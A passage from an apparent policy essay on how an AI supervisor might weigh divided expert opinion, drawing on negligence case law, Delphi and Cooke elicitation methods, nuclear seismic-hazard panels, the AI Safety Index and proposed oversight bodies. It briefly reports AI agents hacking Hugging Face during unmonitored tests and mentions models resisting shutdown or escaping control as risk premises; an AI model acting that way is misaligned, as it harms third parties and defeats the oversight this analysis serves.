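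Scottish law has a similar rule. According to the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *The Montgomery Case*, the injured person must prove that there is a usual and normal practice, that the doctor did not follow it, and that no competent doctor taking ordinary care would have done the same. A supervisor who had to meet these conditions would often fail on the first, because AI developers have no usual practice for how long to test a model.

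The Bolam rule means that judges do not have to settle scientific disputes, but it also allows a profession to set its own standard. MDDUS notes that, on a strict reading of the rule, nobody could prove negligence if bad practice was the norm.

### Opinion that survives scrutiny

The House of Lords dealt with part of this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup and twice had trouble breathing. Nurses called a senior doctor, who did not come. Patrick later collapsed and suffered brain damage. The doctor said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his windpipe, so the court had to decide whether a competent doctor could have made that choice. Five experts said any competent doctor would have used the tube. Three disagreed, because the boy had seemed well between the episodes. According to a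 summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the trial judge also heard that the procedure is invasive and has risks.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. If the experts had to weigh risks against benefits, the judge must be satisfied that they did so and reached a defensible conclusion. Judges will seldom reject the views of distinguished experts, according to the passage reproduced in isurv's summary of the case for surveyors. The Lords found the defence's view logical, and the claim failed, as it had in both lower courts, according to the law firm Timms' *Clinical Negligence*.

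Two older cases show what kind of expert opinion courts reject. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), the Court of Appeal found a family doctor negligent for not giving penicillin to a new mother with infected sores, although several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same. The danger was grave and the drug was cheap. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master*, a Hong Kong case, judges in London found a firm of solicitors negligent for handing over a client's money in the way that nearly all local solicitors did. The practice allowed a dishonest solicitor on the other side to run off with the money, as had happened in this case.

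A supervisor could scrutinise numbers in the same way. MDDUS reports that six patients at Friern had suffered fractures during the treatment before Mr Bolam did. If the consultant's figure meant 1 in 10,000 treatments, one would expect seven fractures only after about 70,000 treatments. Experts who relied on his figure without asking how many treatments the hospital had given would have had a weak argument, however distinguished they were.

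Checking an opinion's logic is less useful when the experts disagree about a premise. Suppose one group argues that a model will not resist being switched off because it has no goals of its own. The conclusion follows well enough from the premise, but other experts dispute that the model has no goals. A supervisor can ask what evidence supports the premise and whether the company looked for evidence against it. If both sides have some evidence, the opinion remains defensible.

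### Risks that experts cannot accept for others

British judges no longer defer to medical opinion on every decision a doctor makes. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. His shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, whatever other doctors usually do.

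The UK Supreme Court explained the limits of a doctor's duty to tell patients about possible treatments in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who later died of inflammation around the heart. She did not consider them a reasonable treatment because he had no clear diagnosis and was not in pain when she saw him. A responsible body of doctors agreed, so she was not negligent. The court left doctors to judge which treatments are reasonable, but held that patients have the right to decide which risks to run.

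Decisions about AI divide in the same way. Whether a test can detect a dangerous ability is a question of professional skill, and a body of expert opinion can support either answer. Whether strangers should bear the remaining danger is more like the patient's decision, although nobody can ask everyone who might be harmed. A developer could therefore cite experts who think its tests were adequate, but it would gain much less from citing experts who think the risk was worth taking.

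### How many experts make a school of thought

In Pennsylvania the judges had to decide whether the support of a respectable minority was enough to defend a doctor's choice. In 1979 the surgeon John Chidester operated on Billy Jones's leg and used a tourniquet to keep blood out of the way. Jones suffered nerve damage that left him with a drop foot. The two sides' experts disagreed about the use of the tourniquet. The trial judge told the jury that a surgeon could rely on a "reputable and respected" body of experts, and the jury found for Chidester.

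In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that where competent doctors are divided, a doctor has a complete defence if "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" in the field recommend the treatment. They need not be a majority, but a small minority isn't enough, and the doctor has to prove that they exist. The court refused to put a figure on "considerable" and noted that courts in several other states, including Florida and Washington, accepted a "respectable minority".

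Counting a practice's supporters makes it harder for a defendant to present one sympathetic expert as a school of thought. One of the judges warned against letting an isolated expert's belief stand against the profession's experience. But a new treatment has few supporters at first, even if it is better. The same is true of a new AI safety method, so a supervisor who judged methods by their number of supporters might fault a developer for being ahead of its peers.

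The judges also disagreed about who should decide whether there were really two schools. The majority left it to the jury, while Justice Zappala thought a judge should decide. An AI supervisor would usually make this decision itself, so it should publish the rule it will use before it has a particular company in mind.

### When a whole industry lags

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the tugs' radio sets, which belonged to the masters personally, did not work. Although only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, the Second Circuit held the owner of the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* responsible in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting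 new devices, that an industry can never set its own tests, and that courts "must in the end say what is required."

The case was easier than this suggests, because a radio was cheap and fairly reliable and gave protection that the tugs could get in no other way. Hand also noted that there was no settled custom, since only some tugs had radios. The principle is harder to apply when a precaution is expensive or nobody knows whether it works, because a judge who overrules a whole industry may be wrong.

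Hand's use of evidence may be more valuable to a supervisor than his principle. Four other tows had taken shelter that day while the weather was still fair, and at least some of their masters had done so after receiving a less alarming forecast than the one the two tugs missed. Hand treated these masters as impartial experts who had formed their opinions in the same circumstances and acted on them. A supervisor could likewise ask what other developers did when they saw similar test results, before anyone knew there would be a dispute. If three of them had delayed their releases, that would be stronger evidence than what their staff later said about a competitor.

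OpenAI already used automated monitors elsewhere, but they did not cover the tests during which its agents hacked Hugging Face. Even if no developer monitored tests of this kind, a supervisor who followed Hand could still ask why the company had not used a tool it already had. The company could answer by showing that extending the monitors would have been expensive or would have spoiled the tests.

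### When a regulator picks a side

A doctor sued over a treatment on which respectable doctors disagree usually wins. But when a company challenges a regulator in an American court for taking one side of a scientific dispute, the disagreement can help the regulator rather than the company.

The leading example is the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10, but it assumed that no dose was safe and set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, without a majority opinion.

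Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit probably left workers facing a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from drinking chlorinated water would plainly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions, and risk protecting people too much, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. OSHA then estimated the risk and set the limit at 1 part per million in 1987.

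The phrase is close to the one in *Bolam*, but there a respectable body of opinion helps a doctor defend a risk that others would not take, whereas here it could help OSHA restrict a risk that others would accept. The agency also needed evidence that the risk was large enough to matter. An AI supervisor could probably meet this condition for cyberattacks after the events of 2026. It would be harder to meet for the danger that an AI might one day escape human control, because a survey of worried experts shows that reputable people hold a view but not what evidence they have for it.

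In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. Environmental groups had objected that nobody could know this. The court upheld the assumption because the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why the uncertainty did not change the decision. It held that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". This deference protected a regulator that had made an optimistic assumption, so an AI supervisor that dismissed a danger could benefit from it just as much as one that took the danger seriously.

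In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still give an agency discretion. The ruling did not end deference to agencies on facts and predictions, and in 2025 the court repeated the Baltimore Gas principle in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

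If a federal statute let an agency act against "unreasonable risks" from AI models, judges would decide whether the phrase covered a model that a company used only internally. They would give the agency considerable room to judge whether a test result pointed to a danger. The agency would therefore be more exposed to challenge over the scope of its powers than over its science. Legal and scientific questions are not always easy to separate, though, since the Benzene case itself depended on how the justices read the word "safe". *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it would not directly govern state officials in California, New York or Illinois.

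### A yardstick for AI developers

Together, the negligence cases suggest that a supervisor should fault a developer's practice only if no responsible body of expert opinion supports it, or if that support does not survive scrutiny. A developer that released a powerful model without any testing for dangerous capabilities would fail, because almost no expert would defend that. Most practices that experts disagree about would pass.

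Much depends on who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and their views tend to differ from those of academics. Excluding company employees would lose their knowledge, but counting each employee's opinion separately would let the largest company form a responsible body of opinion from its own staff.

Suppose 100 employees of one developer each estimate how often a safety filter will fail. Because they have seen the same tests and talk to the same colleagues, their errors are similar, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them. The average of their estimates is then only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2). With a correlation of 0.1, the average from ten experts at different institutions is about as reliable as the average of five independent estimates. Nobody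 knows the real correlations, but a supervisor would learn more from a few experts at different institutions than from many employees of one developer.

The supervisor could count organisations instead of people, for example by requiring support from experts at five or more organisations with no financial interest in the developer. The number is arbitrary, but a percentage would be worse, because the share of experts who support a practice depends heavily on which experts the supervisor surveys. Rival developers should not count as fully independent, because although they may want to criticise a competitor, they all gain if the standard stays low.

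The experts must also know the right subject, since the doctors in *Bolam* had to be skilled in "that particular art". A professor of machine learning may be able to judge whether a filter is easy to fool, but a biologist is better placed to judge whether the answers that get past it would help somebody make a pathogen. The experts must also have seen the results the developer saw, because outsiders can't responsibly support a release if they know only what the company has published. A developer that wanted this defence would therefore have to show its evidence to outsiders, preferably before the release.

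Some people will think five organisations are too few when the possible harm is thousands of deaths. Under *Bolam*, the support of a minority of experts can clear a doctor of negligence even if most of the profession would have acted differently. This rule is easier to accept when the danger falls on one patient who might benefit from the treatment. A supervisor could ask for wider support as the possible harm grows, though it would then be judging how much risk is acceptable.

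The rules also put very different burdens on the two sides:

| Rule | Who has to prove what | Likely result if experts split evenly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* | The injured person must show that no responsible body supports the practice | The defendant wins | A careless profession can approve its own habits |
| *Bolitho* | The injured person must show that the supporting opinion is illogical | The defendant usually wins | Logic cannot settle a dispute about premises |
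| *Jones v. Chidester* | The doctor must show that a considerable number of experts support the practice | The doctor wins | It favours established methods |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | The injured person must show that a sensible precaution was available | The court decides for itself | Judges may overrule experts wrongly |
| Benzene | The agency must show a significant risk | The agency can win by using cautious assumptions | It may have to wait for evidence |
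| British safety law | The company must show that a further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth | The company usually has to take the precaution | It can require costly safeguards against remote dangers |

For a supervisor of AI developers, a mixture of rules would work better than *Bolam* alone. The developer knows why it acted and whom it consulted, so it should have to identify the experts who support its practice and give their reasons, as a doctor must in Pennsylvania. The supervisor would then have to accept the practice unless it could point to a specific flaw in their reasoning, such as a wrong figure, a danger they had not considered, or a cheap precaution they had no good reason to omit. This rule would be easier for the developer to meet than British safety law, under which an even split counts against the company.

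In the invented case, half of the outside experts would have released the model without the six weeks of tests, so the developer would probably pass. The supervisor would first check that these experts came from several organisations, had no stake in the company, and understood the danger that the missing tests were meant to find. It would then ask for their reasons. It would give little weight to experts who approved of the release only because nothing went wrong afterwards, or who never saw the test results. If the rest had compared the danger with the disadvantages of waiting and could explain why the finished tests were enough, the supervisor could not fault the release by this standard, even if its own staff would have waited. The answer would change if the most important missing test would have taken three days and cost almost nothing, since the experts would then have to explain why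 the company did not run it.

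## Turning divided expert opinion into a finding

A court can clear a doctor without deciding which experts are right, but a supervisor who applies a limit on risk has to publish one verdict, and needs an estimate to compare with the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model will help somebody carry out a mass killing within a year, and the supervisor consults three experts. A virologist puts the chance at 1 in a million because she thinks the hard part is laboratory skill. A professor of machine learning says 1 in 10,000. A security researcher, who has repeatedly seen attackers get past filters, says 1 in 100.

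### Asking the same people again

Before combining the answers, the supervisor should find out whether the three experts are answering the same question. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method for this in the 1950s. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. The organisers kept the experts apart but passed information and reasoning between them, then questioned them again. By the end, the highest estimate was about twice the lowest.

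A modern Delphi study works in much the same way. Answers are anonymous, and the rounds continue until the answers settle or a planned number of rounds is complete. Saeri and colleagues, who used the method to survey 272 experts, chose it because anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague or to the majority, and because reading other people's reasons removes disagreement that comes from misread definitions or hasty thinking. The security researcher may have counted every killing by someone who used the model, while the virologist counted only those that could not have happened without it. Once they agree on a definition, their estimates may move closer.

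The method depends heavily on how the organiser words the question. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their descriptions of harm could have moved some risks above or below their 10 per cent line. They also asked about harm to AI systems, for which their scale had no category. Several experts said their ratings for that question mainly reflected uncertainty about how to read it.

Agreement at the end of a Delphi study doesn't prove that the answer is right, because experts may move towards the middle to avoid standing out. Nobody ever tested the RAND estimate, so its accuracy is unknown. Experts may also still disagree at the end, as in the 272-expert study, where opinions on the worst outcomes stayed far apart after three rounds. The supervisor then needs a rule for combining their opinions.

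### One set of answers, two verdicts

Most people would add up the three estimates and divide by three. This arithmetic mean is about 1 in 300, more than three times the limit. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes the cube root, which gives 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Compared with a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Who can change the result alone |
|---|---|---|---|
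| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 300 | Above it | Anybody who gives a high estimate |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | Below it | Anybody who gives an extremely low estimate |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Below it | Hardly anybody |

Each mean rests on a different idea of why the experts disagree. The arithmetic mean makes sense if only one of the three is right and the supervisor has no idea which. There is then a one in three chance that the true risk is 1 in 100, which alone puts the overall risk above the limit. The geometric mean makes sense if all three are trying to measure the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because their errors then tend to cancel out.

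With three experts, a single estimate above 3 in 1,000 pushes the arithmetic mean over the limit, whatever the other two think. The supervisor would have to recruit eight more people who agreed with the virologist to bring the mean back below the limit. The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low estimates. If the virologist lowered her estimate to 1 in a trillion, the result would fall to 1 in a million. If she said exactly zero, the result would be zero, however high the other estimates were.

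A supervisor should announce the rule for combining experts' answers before anybody answers, because choosing it afterwards means choosing the verdict, and both the company and its critics could fairly say so. Experts who know the rule may exaggerate in whichever direction helps their side. The median is the hardest to manipulate, but it would be the same if the security researcher had said 1 in 2.

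For disasters that would kill many people, there is a stronger case for using the arithmetic mean than the geometric mean. If a disaster would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is about 340 with the arithmetic mean and 10 with the geometric mean. A supervisor who thinks the security researcher has a one in three chance of being right cannot reasonably plan for 10 deaths.

But the supervisor may not think that. Suppose it gives the security researcher less weight and divides the rest equally between the other two. The combined estimate stays above the limit until the researcher's weight falls below about 10 per cent. This framing is more useful, because people can argue about whether the researcher deserves a weight of 10 per cent and may be able to collect evidence about it.

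### Scoring the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to collect that evidence in the 1980s. In his "classical model", experts answer test questions along with the real ones. Colson and Cooke explain in *Expert Elicitation* that the test questions come from the experts' own field and have answers the organisers can check.

Experts give a range for each answer. In *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, from a study of how the fish might affect Lake Erie if they became established there, experts gave three figures for each quantity. They thought the true value had a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest figure, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest. About one true value in ten should therefore fall outside a good judge's ranges.

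Cooke's model scores experts on calibration and information. Calibration is the probability that a perfectly accurate judge would do at least as badly by chance. On ten test questions, an expert scores about 0.68 if five true values fall between their lowest and middle figures, four between their middle and highest, and one above their highest. An overconfident expert, with three values below the range, three above it and four inside, scores about 0.002. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving a very wide range, such as ten to a billion inhabitants for a city.

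The organisers multiply each expert's calibration and information scores to get that expert's weight, and usually give no weight to anybody whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration affects the weights more, because it can differ several hundredfold between experts while information usually differs by much less. The organisers then use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

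There is a fair amount of evidence that weighting experts by their performance on test questions works. Colson and Cooke report that, judged by such questions, fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, but that comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. When researchers set the weights on 80 per cent of the questions and checked them on the rest, equal weights were somewhat better calibrated. Performance weights gave much narrower ranges, though, and scored better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and narrowness.

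Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining experts' judgements into a single best estimate. Compared with averaging the experts' middle figures, combining their full ranges with equal weights improved predictions by 29 per cent, and using performance weights improved them by 58 per cent. Much of this research comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who have a reason to favour performance weights, but even their figures suggest that a supervisor could gain something just by asking for ranges and combining them equally.

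### Are there test questions for an AI catastrophe?

The best test questions would be close to the danger itself. For biological weapons, experts could predict how much a model's help improves beginners' performance on laboratory tasks, and a trial would then show who was right. Such trials are rare, and the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that no company had run one on the flagship model they assessed. Other predictions are easier to check, such as how many hours a team of attackers will need to get past a new filter, or what a model will score on a test.

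Experts have a mixed record on questions of this kind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, about half specialists and half "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier contests. In 2025 it checked the forecasts that had come due. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, including this one, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists 25 per cent.

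A supervisor who used these four questions as a test would give more weight to the AI specialists, and so to their higher estimate of the risk of extinction. They had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for the superforecasters. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due, and the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction. The four questions show that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the supervisor cannot use them to decide whom to believe about the worst outcomes.

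One reason to expect this is that predicting a model's score in a mathematics contest takes different knowledge from predicting whether an untrained murderer can follow the model's instructions. Test questions also can't check very small probabilities directly. To find out whether events that someone rates "1 in 10,000" happen that often, the supervisor would need tens of thousands of such forecasts.

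Test questions could still show which experts are overconfident. If the security researcher's ranges missed six true values out of ten, the supervisor would have good reason to doubt the precision of the researcher's 1 in 100 estimate. The same would apply to the virologist's estimate of 1 in a million. The supervisor should give less weight to experts who score badly, but be much slower to treat those who score well as authorities on catastrophes.

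### How nuclear regulators handle earthquakes

American nuclear regulators faced the problem of a single alarming expert in the 1980s. Two groups had calculated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States, one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and one for the electricity industry. Livermore's average estimates were much higher, partly because one of its five ground-motion specialists expected far stronger shaking than the other four, and that specialist's figures dominated the arithmetic mean.

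The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its procedure in 1997. Under this procedure, a team tries to describe the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best estimate, the reasonable alternatives around it, and the extremes that the evidence doesn't rule out. The committee did not want analysts to decide which interpretations to include by counting how many experts held each one.

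SSHAC separates roles that a normal expert panel mixes up:

- A proponent argues for a particular model and may be as one-sided as he or she likes.
- An evaluator examines every proponent's model and the data behind it, without favouring any.
- An integrator combines the defensible models into one distribution and takes responsibility for the result.

The same people often evaluate and then integrate. One person may also be a proponent at one time and an evaluator at another, as long as everybody knows which role that person is taking.

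The larger studies hold three workshops. At the first, the team identifies the questions that affect the hazard most and the data available. At the second, proponents defend rival models and the evaluators question them. The team then draws up a logic tree. Each branch is a possible answer to one question, such as whether a fault breaks in short sections or along its whole length, and the team gives each branch a weight. At the third workshop, the team presents a draft and hears criticism. Independent reviewers follow the study from the beginning and report on whether the team considered all the serious views and justified its weights.

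In the example, the virologist and the security researcher would be proponents. The virologist would have to show that the need for laboratory skill stops people, and the researcher would have to show what an attacker gains by getting past the filter. The evaluators might decide that 1 in a million is not defensible because it ignores attackers who hire a trained biologist. They might also find that the researcher's 1 in 100 assumes every determined attacker has a laboratory. The team would then give weights to corrected versions of these views and publish its reasons. The weights would still be judgements, but a company that objected to one could respond to the published reasons.

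The largest SSHAC studies take years, while developers release new models every few months. But the procedure has four levels, and the simplest is little more than a careful literature review by a small team. A supervisor could occasionally run a large study on questions common to all models, such as how much laboratory skill matters, and run a small one for each release. The evaluators would need to have no stake in the outcome, which is harder to arrange for AI than for earthquakes. The developer's staff could still serve as proponents, who are not expected to be neutral.

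### The AI Safety Index

Supervisors have not yet used any of these procedures to judge an AI developer. The closest existing exercise is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. The latest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

The Future of Life Institute chose seven volunteer reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li are machine learning researchers at North American universities, and Yi Zeng heads an institute for AI safety in Beijing. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a campaign group for young people. However, the reviewers are not a cross-section of expert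 opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them share significant concerns about advanced AI.

The reviewers work from grading sheets that the institute's staff compile from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. The staff also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five replied. The reviewers see no confidential records, and the institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Some indicators reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

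Each reviewer gives letter grades in the areas they know and decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each area. It then averages the six areas to get an overall score, so a company can make up for a failure in one area with good marks in another. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. If the institute took a geometric mean of the published letter grades, all six would score zero overall.

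The top grade was a C+, for Anthropic with 2.66. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to 2.28 in 2026. A C+ starts at 2.3, so this small drop lowered OpenAI's grade to a C in the main table, though the text of the 2026 report still calls it a C+. If five reviewers graded each area, two of them could have restored the C+ by each raising one grade by a third of a letter. The panel had also gained a member since the last edition, and the institute had added two indicators, so a change of 0.03 is not evidence of any change at OpenAI.

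The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it knows how far the reviewers differed. An average of 2.0 could come from seven Cs or from three As, a C and three Fs. The reviewers' comments suggest some disagreement. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The institute could publish the range of grades without names, as Delphi studies do, and still protect its reviewers from pressure.

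### What the grades show about culture

One of the six areas is governance and accountability, which covers company structure, whistleblowing policies, and whether staff can raise concerns in practice. The institute's staff also scored each whistleblowing policy on 29 points.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
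| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

The reviewers judged the companies' conduct as well as their policies. Google DeepMind's policy scored almost as well as Anthropic's, but its governance grade was more than a full letter lower. The reviewers cited complaints of retaliation and staff protests about military contracts. Meta lost marks for enforcing an agreement that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from criticising the company, at $50,000 a breach. SaferAI scored only the commitments in the companies' frameworks.

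The institute has also set a numerical standard for good culture, which the European Union's code avoids doing. At least 70 per cent of staff should agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The threshold is arbitrary, but a survey can show whether a company meets it. No company scored any points for checking, for a year after an investigation, that nobody was punishing the person who had complained.

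The reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's safety advisory group. They could not tell who at Google DeepMind had the authority to halt a release against the executives' wishes. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could accept both criticisms.

However, the evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C for governance does not reflect its agents' later attack on Hugging Face or its later dismissal of three safety researchers. The institute concedes that relying on documented practices may undervalue hard-to-measure things such as safety culture. Companies that journalists watch closely also build up a record of incidents, while a less closely watched company may have none on record because nobody has looked.

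Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model. But Mistral had not published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and it could publish both without changing how it releases models.

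### Putting the refused delay to a panel

In the invented case, the supervisor would begin by asking the divided experts one precise question, such as how likely the unfinished tests were to reveal a danger serious enough to stop the release. It would collect their answers and reasons anonymously, circulate them, and ask again. Some experts might turn out to have been arguing about the model's benefits rather than the tests. The supervisor would then combine the remaining estimates by a rule it had announced beforehand, and publish the spread of estimates along with the verdict. If the combined estimate exceeded the limit only because a few experts gave high figures, the supervisor should say how much weight those experts would need for the verdict to stand, and why it thinks they deserve it. The safety team can still finish its tests after the release, and the results would be an unusually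 good check on the experts' forecasts, provided the experts wrote them down before seeing the results. The supervisor could use the results to help decide whom to trust in the next dispute, but could not hold them against managers who had to decide without them.

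## Who should have the last word

An expert panel can tell a supervisor how far opinions differ, but somebody with authority still has to decide what happens to the company. By December 2026, governments, legislators and AI companies had set up or proposed several kinds of body that could make that decision. They differ mainly in who picks the experts, who pays them, and whether a company can ignore a decision it disagrees with.

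### A public agency with its own scientists

The European Union's AI Office already has legal powers over frontier AI developers. It is part of the European Commission, employs its own technical staff, and is funded from the EU budget. The AI Act adds a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, whom the Commission selects and who must be independent of AI companies. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission then decides whether to investigate, and it can order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

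The best argument for this arrangement is that the agency needs neither the company's money nor its consent. It also answers indirectly to elected governments. But a public agency must compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more, and its experts see a new model later than the company's own staff do. The Commission also wants AI investment in Europe, which gives it a reason to be lenient with developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge it by.

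The British and American institutes are good at testing models, but they test by agreement with developers and can't give orders or stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, has recruited researchers from leading AI companies and universities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in the Department of Commerce. They show that governments can hire capable people, but an institute that relies on invitations has to worry about whether its next report will lose it future invitations. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a similar centre in American law.

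Some members of Congress want stronger public powers. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks private audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

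### An industry body under public oversight

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nearly all American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, a private organisation funded by their fees. Representatives of the industry and the public sit on its board. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

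*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. They plan to set it up by early 2027. Such a body could pay industry salaries and change its tests whenever models changed. A common rule would also protect a careful company from less careful rivals.

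FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, though, and an AI body might start with three. Three companies can settle on a comfortable standard much more easily than 3,000, and can write it so that a fourth finds it hard to meet. Another difference is that FINRA's authority comes from law. The AI companies can found a testing body by themselves, but they can't compel a competitor to join or give a federal agency a veto over their rules. FINRA also spends much of its effort on conduct that everybody already condemns, such as stealing from clients, while an AI body would first have to decide what counts as misconduct.

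Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies, including some Chinese ones, test one another's models. Competitors have the skill to do this, but they also have a reason to fail a rival's model, or to pass it in the hope that the rival will pass theirs in return.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

California's legislators have considered two ways for a state to recognise private auditors. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have helped developers defend lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report an auditor's misconduct. The state would have judged whether an auditor's methods were good enough under SB 813, while AB 1405 would mainly have let the public see who the auditors were. Neither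 scheme was operating by December 2026.

The idea behind SB 813 has since reached Congress. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

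The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then halt the model's development, release or internal use.

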